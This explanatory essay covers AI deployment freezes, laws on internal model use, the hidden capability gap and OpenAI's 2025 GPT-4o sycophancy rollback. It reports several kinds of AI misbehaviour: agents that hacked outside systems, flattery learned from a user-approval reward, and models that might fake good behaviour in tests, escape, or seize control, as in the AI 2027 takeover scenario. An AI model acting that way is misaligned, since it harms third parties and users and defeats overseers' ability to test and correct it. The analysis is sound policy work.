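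Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each does better by continuing whatever its rivals do, so they all race. An agreement can change this only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it. Anthropic accordingly distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the industry, and wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for the latter as soon as possible.

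Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign. In her view, pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which no fixed delay can guarantee. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, was less satisfied. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the changes were a good first step, but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents and wanted them to use the extra time to build some.

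The summer's pauses fall short of Adler's standard. OpenAI's framework gave outsiders some warning that a Critical model would trigger a halt, but it did not specify what evidence would end one. The company decided for itself when its largest run was safe to restart. Anthropic disclosed its RL pause after most of the work had resumed, so rivals could not have responded to it at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an independent study from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, before the pauses began.

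On 4 September, a group of legislators urged all frontier developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). To verify a pause in RL, inspectors would need access to records of what a company runs on its research computers and a way to tell a large training run from the smaller runs and safety tests that both companies continued during their pauses.

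## Laws that apply when a model is released

Current laws give regulators little access to records of that kind. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their most detailed duties on developers when a model is released. Some provisions cover internal use, but they mostly require the company to provide its own account of the risks. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model or letting its staff use one.

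### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts by default as posing "systemic risk". According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the forecasting blog AI Futures Notes, a developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and meet cybersecurity requirements to offer such a model in the EU.

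The Act applies to "placing on the market", which means making an AI system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. It also applies to "putting into service", which means supplying an AI system for its first use, including "for own use". A company that sets up an AI system for its own staff in the EU may therefore come under the Act without selling anything.

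However, the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. Its frontier rules apply to models, and its scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually use a model through such a system, with tools and access to company data, so *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that the Act would cover most models in working use inside a company.

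The Act's definition of a general-purpose model counts against this reading, because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, although it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper thought a separate exemption for research might also exempt internal systems, but in a later version of their paper they read it as covering only work that comes before any use of the system, internal or external. They also argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't count as scientific research. Regulators have yet to test these boundaries.

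The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. It covers internal models more clearly than the Act does. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They must re-evaluate a model when its training compute, inference compute or access to tools crosses certain thresholds, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

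But the Model Report, which contains the detailed test results, is due only on "placing a model on the market". For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. This seems to conflict with Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. Signatories also choose their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a company could decide that internal use needs weaker safeguards.

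### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The report covers matters such as the model's capabilities and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. A limited release to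 outside partners can count as deployment, since they are third parties. Project Glasswing, which gave partners but not the general public access to Mythos Preview, probably counted.

The law's concern with risk goes beyond this trigger. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that "catastrophic risk" includes danger from a model's development, storage or use as well as its deployment. Developers above the revenue threshold, which the law calls large frontier developers, have several duties that cover internal use:

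- They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- Under that framework, they must review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
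- They must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns.

A developer may replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule". Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The framework the law requires must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

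New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect at the start of 2027. Its trigger and rules on internal use are nearly identical to California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report most critical incidents, and the act has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers. It covers models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Large developers must register with a state office before doing any of these things and renew every two years. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

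### Where internal use slips through

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with an earlier Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment.

California's and New York's laws both impose a duty when internal use of a model is "extensive", but neither specifies whether that depends on how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how much they rely on it. The Senate proposal would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, even for unreleased models. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves "the custody of the developer".

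Another gap is that companies assess internal models at fixed times, although the models change constantly. Developers have to keep a public product fairly stable for their customers, but they can alter an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable. The company may still not have to disclose anything between quarterly summaries, because it decides which changes are significant and can treat each one as minor.

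Regulators also don't know which internal models exist. The Senate proposal would let officials demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the company had the model. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. Both states ask for summaries rather than the underlying test data, so officials cannot independently check what a company tells them. By contrast, US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

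Hugging Face could detect OpenAI's agents in July 2026 only because the agents had reached its servers. If they had damaged only OpenAI's own network, nobody outside the company would have known unless OpenAI or an employee reported it.

### A developer that never sells its model

Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year from older products and has offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris. In early 2027 it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. From 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028 all three offices use the model for AI research, and the company never offers it to anyone else.

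| When | What the company must do | Under which rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before developing or using the model in New York | Register with the state | RAISE Act |
| Before extensive internal use | Have a public safety framework in place and review the risk assessments | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
| About every three months | Send each state a confidential summary of internal-use risks | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
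| After a critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
| Throughout the model's life | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | EU code of practice, if the company has signed it and the Act covers the model |
| Never | Publish a transparency report | SB 53 and RAISE Act |

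Over the year, the company would send each state about four summaries it had written itself. The public could read the company's safety framework but might never learn that the model existed. Neither state would require outside testing of the model or set a date by which the company had to stop using it. In the EU, the company might also have to provide a Model Report, depending on how regulators read Recital 97.

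A company has fewer duties if it has no products and is funded by investors. If its revenue is below $500 million, it isn't a large frontier developer, so it doesn't have to register in New York, publish a framework or send summaries to either state. In California its main remaining duty would be to report critical safety incidents. A company that does only internal research could therefore face fewer rules than one that also runs a popular chatbot.

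The company could also probably avoid the AI Act by cutting off the Paris office's access to the model, since the "own use" rule depends on use in the EU. It could try to keep the model below 10^26 FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach in a single run. California's threshold is harder to avoid because later fine-tuning and RL count toward the total.

### Three bills in Congress

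In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major frontier AI bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | At release | Internal use and training | Status on 4 December 2026 |
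|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations assess developers; no binding federal safety standards | The July version allowed emergency orders against development and internal use | Introduced in July with support from both parties; since revised by Rep. Lori Trahan, without her Republican co-lead |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve each advanced model | The approval requirement applies to release | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
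| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models, which must meet federal standards | Tests before internal deployment; possible limits on growth in capability or on inputs to development | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a deployment freeze that ends when a model passes its tests. Hashim and colleagues compare it to the informal approvals the Trump administration already gives, but the Act would give those approvals a legal basis.

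The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. That version tied coverage to spending on AI research and development, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* explains. It could therefore have covered a developer with no sales, which avoided one weakness in the state laws.

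The July bill also gave the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could order a halt to a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

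Under the July bill, officials could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That might have discouraged improvised measures like the export controls of June 2026, though officials could still have cited a different kind of risk. The bill also barred new state rules on catastrophic risk, but Trahan has since dropped that provision.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that directly provides for slowing development across the industry, although it would leave the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, to decide whether to do so and by how much. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before either internal or external deployment, so the hypothetical developer above could not keep its model from them. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what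 goes into a model's development, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. AI Futures Notes, published before the July break-ins, raised the concern that liability would delay releases without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, since under a rule like this OpenAI could have had to pay for harm done by an unreleased model.

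The bill's sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and draft text on 2 December. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, after the hypothetical company had finished its year of internal research.

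Passage by March looks unlikely in any case, because the current Congress ends in early January and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Outside groups have pushed for rules on internal use. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Senate for mandatory independent checks before models are deployed "both internally and externally". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute.

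### Why lawmakers start with release

Regulators can easily tell when a company has released a model, and they can learn a good deal about it even if the company is uncooperative. Users report problems, researchers test the model, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Internal use produces no such evidence, so a law against some form of it would be hard to enforce.

Regulating at release also fits existing product-safety law, under which a manufacturer finishes a product, someone checks it against a standard, and the manufacturer sells it. Legislators can adapt that sequence to AI without deciding when a research tool has become a working system. That is hard to decide under any rule on internal use, because a model that helps write its successor's code is both a tool in daily operation and part of a research project.

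A broad rule could burden ordinary research. Staff run many versions of a model, and most never leave a test environment. If each needed a formal assessment, researchers might try fewer ideas, including ideas for making models safer. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets in their unreleased models, and files given to a regulator could leak. The American Enterprise Institute defends transparency-based laws on related grounds, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

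Kwon and Casper accept most of these difficulties but think regulators can manage them, as they do in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They suggest basing duties on what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems, though regulators would have trouble verifying this. They also suggest requiring an assessment once a model has used a set amount of inference compute. A company could not avoid the assessment by calling its work research, and the rule would spare most short experiments. But it might cover a harmless model that staff use heavily and miss a dangerous one they use rarely.

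The argument about research has weakened as companies have started using internal models for more of their work. It is a good reason not to require a full review of every test version, but it is weak when applied to a model that hundreds of employees use every day. Anthropic employees used Mythos Preview this way for weeks before the company said anything about it publicly.

AI Futures Notes raises a different objection, that release rules may do harm even when they work as intended. It lists the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among policies that could delay public releases while companies keep using their best models internally, though its author is far from confident that the laws do more harm than good. California's SB 53 probably causes little direct delay, since a developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release. An approval system like the MONITOR Act's could delay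 a release for much longer.

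## The argument that delaying release alone widens a hidden capability gap

The worry about release rules in AI Futures Notes, the blog of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, comes from a broader argument against delaying release alone. The blog's post *Beware delaying public deployment* dates from the end of June 2026, when the public could not use Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. It tentatively recommends that nobody delay a public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

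If developers delay release but keep training, the internal-public gap grows. This gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use. Some gap is normal, because developers test models before they release them. The post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it.

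### Why a check at release may come too late

The post is mainly about two dangers: a misaligned AI that takes over, and a small group of people who use AI to seize extreme power. It reduces the route to either one to a loop:

1. A company lets its staff use a new model, and the model does AI research that produces a stronger successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. If not, the company puts it to work on research and the loop starts again.

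In this simplified story, a safety check at release comes before the catastrophe but after the model that did the research has shaped its successor's aims. If that model was misaligned, or loyal to a few people, its successor probably will be too.

A company could still refuse to release the successor, and the post accepts that this might work in theory, since an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a wide release. But it gives several reasons to expect failure. The successor may be able to fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would add pressure to release such a useful model. The model could also escape, or someone could steal its weights and release it. One reader commented that internal models seemed much more likely than released ones to take over, which would make a check at release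 even less useful.

This argument deserves more weight when the model does more of the research. While people still choose the experiments and review the code, a misaligned model has to influence the research without their noticing. Once it does nearly all the work, they have little chance of detecting that influence.

A wide gap also means outsiders judge AI by models that are well out of date. Governments and the public have less time to react to each advance, and fewer people have the strongest models. Outside safety researchers have weaker models to study and use in their work.

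### The AI 2027 scenario and Apollo's report

The post illustrates its argument with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain keeps its best models for internal use. By early 2026, these models make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them. China steals the weights of a leading model in 2027, which intensifies the race. Late that year, a model called Agent-4 takes over all of OpenBrain's AI research and builds Agent-5, which is misaligned.

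By December 2027 Agent-5 is far more capable than any person, and company and government leaders defer to it. Public models are months behind, so only the company and a few senior officials have seen the explosion in capability, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. In the ending the authors thought more likely, one of Agent-5's descendants kills nearly everyone in 2030. The post argues that the chance to prevent this had passed more than two years earlier.

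*AI 2027* is a detailed guess about one possible future, so it can't serve as evidence that the argument is right. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they aimed for the most likely answer on the main points, then filled in details that were individually improbable. He puts the probability of the particular aims they gave the scenario's AI at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and its AI turns out to be aligned, but the authors could not write a realistic version that did not depend on luck.

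They have since moved their forecasts back. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2028 for AI that matches top experts at essentially all mental work. By the time of the interview, his median was about 2030, and he put the chance of such AI by the end of 2027 at roughly 20 per cent. Lifland's median was around 2035, though he thought recent models might justify an earlier date.

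Apollo Research raises similar concerns in a 2025 report, which it bases on the expectation that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. A company might use a misaligned model for AI research and lose control of what the model produces. It might also gain enormous power without anyone outside being able to detect or check it. Companies used to have to hire many people to grow quickly, which outsiders could see. If internal models do the work instead, a company could pull far ahead with few visible signs beyond its data centres. A deployment freeze removes product launches, which are among the clearest remaining signs of what a developer can do.

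Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the gap wide. AI Frontiers points out that if a model can do a researcher's job, selling access to it gives rivals the same help. A better hidden model is also more valuable to a thief. RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers, the highest of which should withstand the world's most elite attackers. Google described its protections for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, as in line with level two.

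### Deployment overhang

When a deployment freeze ends, the capabilities withheld during it could reach the world all at once. In a deployment overhang, unlike a compute overhang, the stronger model already exists and the company's staff are using it.

Suppose that internal models are three months ahead of public ones when a freeze begins. Measure the gap in months of progress at the pace before the freeze. If L is the gap at the start, t is the number of months since then and p is the pace of internal progress relative to the old pace, then

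gap = L + p × t

| Months into the freeze | Gap if the pace is unchanged (p = 1) | Gap if internal AI speeds research by half (p = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 | 12 | 16.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 21 |

The 15-month gap in the middle column arises without any acceleration in progress. A faster pace would widen the gap somewhat even without a freeze, because a three-month delay would then cover 4.5 months of progress. The example assumes the company can still pay for training while it has nothing new to sell.

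One measure of a model's capability is the length of software task that it can complete half the time. In August 2025, AI Frontiers quoted an estimate from the evaluation group METR that this length was about two hours for GPT-5 and had been doubling roughly every seven months. If the public had a model at that level and the trend continued, a normal three-month gap would give the company's staff a model that could manage 2.7-hour tasks. A 15-month gap would raise that to nearly nine hours, and a 21-month gap to 16.

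If the freeze ended with the release of the best internal model, the public would get the whole jump in capability in a day. Employers, schools and security teams would have had no experience with the models in between.

A developer that has kept its intermediate models can instead release them in order. Suppose it releases one a month, each three months of progress better than the last. If research continues at the old pace, the public catches up by two months of progress each month, so the gap shrinks from 15 months back to 3 in half a year. If research runs at 1.5 times the old pace, shrinking the gap from 21 months back to 4.5 takes 11 months, almost as long as the freeze itself. If developers also paused training during these releases, that would take five and a half months, so a short training moratorium could be a useful way out of a deployment freeze.

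Releasing models in order is harder when several companies have been waiting. Each would like to skip its older models and launch its best one before its rivals do, so the releases would need a common schedule and someone to enforce it. The schedule would be pointless if someone stole a model during the freeze.

### Does internal AI speed up research?

The evidence from 2026 shows AI doing a large share of the work in AI research, but it is much less clear that research as a whole has sped up.

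Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows how far apart the two can be. Staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but by the company's estimate, doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain. If the pace rises as a fixed power a of productivity, then

40^a = 2, so a ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On that assumption, Mythos Preview made progress about 1.3 times as fast, and a 12-month freeze would leave a gap of nearly 19 months. These estimates are rough, because the shape of the curve is a guess and the fourfold figure comes from a survey.

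Google was more cautious still, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), although some parts of the work were becoming automated. AI agents wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to review changes.

Google's leaders sounded more excited. In a discussion about Argon that the company shared that month, co-founder Sergey Brin said that models had begun to help build their successors and that AI development inside Google was accelerating. According to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider, he added that by the time people saw the video about Argon's launch, Google would be several models ahead internally. People in a position to know rarely describe the gap between internal and public models, though the number of models doesn't show how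 much better the internal ones are. He may have meant the three further versions of Gemini 4 that Google released in the next five weeks.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But he did not claim that the process runs without people (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

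These remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. Research may be getting harder, in which case AI could be a major reason that progress has kept its old pace. AI's effect may also have grown since the report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to settle this, and executives have an interest in sounding optimistic about their own models. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, and frequent releases tend to narrow the gap between internal and public models.

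*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a more direct measurement by testing how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. On each of eight AI research tasks, the model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model writes the code, runs it and reports back. The second model is always the same, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

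Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score ÷ compute the model needs to reach it

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The frontier models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

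The estimated size of the capability gap that a freeze would hide depends heavily on the choice between these measures. If both trends continued, a 15-month gap would mean a 32-fold difference in the compute multiplier but only about a twofold difference in final results. The 32-fold figure is unreliable because it extrapolates a trend that is less than a year old. Still, it illustrates how a freeze could reserve a large research advantage for a few companies, even if the hidden models' results looked only moderately better.

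Real research would probably benefit less, because TasteVal's tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, and they don't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new method, but none of the human submissions did either. The models were also worse at judging whether a small improvement was real or noise.

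Jaffe and Sherburn also put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the probability of a runaway driven by better research judgement alone from 51 to 88 per cent. They call these results naive extrapolations because both depend on the trend continuing and carrying over to frontier research.

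The 1.5-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* imagined for early 2026 therefore looks too high for Google as late as October, and probably somewhat high for Anthropic. The case against a long freeze still holds, because the gap reaches 15 months even without any speed-up. The danger of a misaligned model shaping its successor depends on how much of the research people still supervise, and that share could change quickly. According to 凤凰网, the company Gladstone AI interviewed researchers, largely from leading developers, for a report, and most of them expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months.

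### Reasons to delay release anyway

Public release gives criminals the same model as everyone else. AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Its author is unsure about the effect over one to five years, because gradual releases show people what the risks are and let more of them work on defences. The author expects delay to do harm in the long run, because the gravest threats may come from technologies that superintelligence invents, and society will handle those better if it has had time to adapt.

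One possible strategy is to keep public models permanently behind the best ones, so that defenders always have a better model than attackers. AI Frontiers argues that such a delay has some value as an "adaptation buffer". Results from Project Glasswing suggest that the delay works best for defenders with the staff to use it, since Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws while volunteer maintainers fell behind. The strategy also fails badly if the freeze collapses, because defenders then face a large jump in attackers' capabilities instead of a small one.

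The answer may differ by field. AI Futures Notes considers biological attacks harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but thinks developers can train models to refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. The author also believed that models at the level of Mythos Preview posed little risk of a global catastrophe. If a later model had weak safeguards and could help someone start a pandemic, the short-term risk would be a strong reason to hold it back, even if that widened the capability gap.

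Release also helps rival developers, who can use the model for their own research or train their models on its output, which is called distillation. Either would speed up AI development generally and shrink the leader's lead. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. A smaller lead would also shorten the "surgical pause" from the 2023 debate, in which a leading company stops for about as long as its lead lasts, and so leave less time for safety work. AI Futures Notes guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. Such a block might also hinder outside safety researchers, whose work can look much like frontier research.

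A limited release might avoid many of these problems. A company could give the model to outside safety researchers, policymakers and some businesses, who could then warn everyone else. AI Futures Notes argues that this would miss most of the benefits, because wide use reveals more about what a model can do and makes the public more aware of it.

Part of that loss comes from secrecy, which a company can reduce without releasing the model. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, calls for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) asks companies to disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they haven't released, and to protect whistleblowers better. Measures like these would let governments see how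 large the gap was and how fast it was growing. They would do little about the advantage the company gets from using the model, so they address the worry about public awareness much better than the worry about concentrated power.

A freeze on release could also be a first step towards a wider halt, because officials who can block a release may find it easier to extend that power to internal use. AI Futures Notes considers this very possible, but hopes that people who support a delay for that reason will acknowledge it, at least to themselves. So far, the events of 2026 offer little evidence that release delays lead to wider halts. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview led to a public release of a similar model, with no lasting halt to internal use. OpenAI's new alignment check before internal use came after its models attacked other companies' systems, and was unrelated to any release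 delay.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

In a footnote, AI Futures Notes proposes that once a model can do all or nearly all of AI research, its developer should have to release it to the public before using it for that research, reversing the usual order. A freeze on release would therefore also freeze the model's most important internal use, though the company could still train new models with the help of older ones.

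If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic could not have started using the model for research on 24 February. It would have had to release the model first, or wait until it had safeguards it trusted. The post says an early release would have been preferable. If neither internal use nor release of a more dangerous model would be acceptable, the footnote suggests that the model may be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

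The rule would give companies a strong reason to finish safety work, because they could not use a model in their own research while they delayed. It would also tempt them to release too early, and it would be as hard to police as any other limit on internal use.

Internal use also helps a company judge whether a model is aligned. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour by watching its own staff use the model. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. A Redwood blog post says the quality of such assessments is not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. AI Futures Notes accepts that internal use can provide useful evidence, but would prefer that companies first use a new model for lower-stakes work than building its successor.

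## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what is learned from public use

One argument for early release is that developers and the public learn things from wide use that they don't learn from private testing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The update had passed OpenAI's checks, but the company saw the problem after release and withdrew the update within days.

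### What happened

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched users' feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. That night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

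After the update, GPT‑4o flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful statements. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then.

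The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers on several things at once, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

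A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let the total reward for an answer be

R = (1 − w) × main score + w × user score

where w is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a user score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
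| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once w passes one third, training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody has asked for it.

### Which checks missed it

| Check before launch | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
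| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | They dealt mostly with malicious users |

A larger user trial would not have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI surer that people liked the model. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped cause the fault, so it was a poor independent check.

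OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company considered holding the update back after the expert testers raised their doubts. It released the update because the user trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. This weakens the incident as evidence for public release, since a developer that took its own testers more seriously might have found the fault in private. Public use did show how serious the fault was. OpenAI also said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier.

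OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review process and planned, in some cases, an extra trial phase for users who volunteer.

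That conclusion makes a deployment freeze harder to draft. The forum proposal for minimum gaps between frontier releases exempts minor updates, so it would have allowed this one. A training moratorium that covered reinforcement learning would have blocked the update, but it would also have stopped OpenAI from training a better-behaved replacement.

### Iterative deployment and GPT-2

OpenAI calls learning from a series of releases "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-like general ability, to arrive in one jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than those systems needed. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the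 current one.

This argument works only if each model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to still apply. A long deployment freeze makes that less likely for the public, because the first model released afterward may be much stronger than the last one they used.

OpenAI's first well-known experiment with gradual release was GPT-2, a text generator announced in February 2019. Fearing malicious use, OpenAI withheld the full model at first and released a small version, then progressively larger ones, ending with the full model that November. It reported then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but did not think this was reliable enough to use alone.

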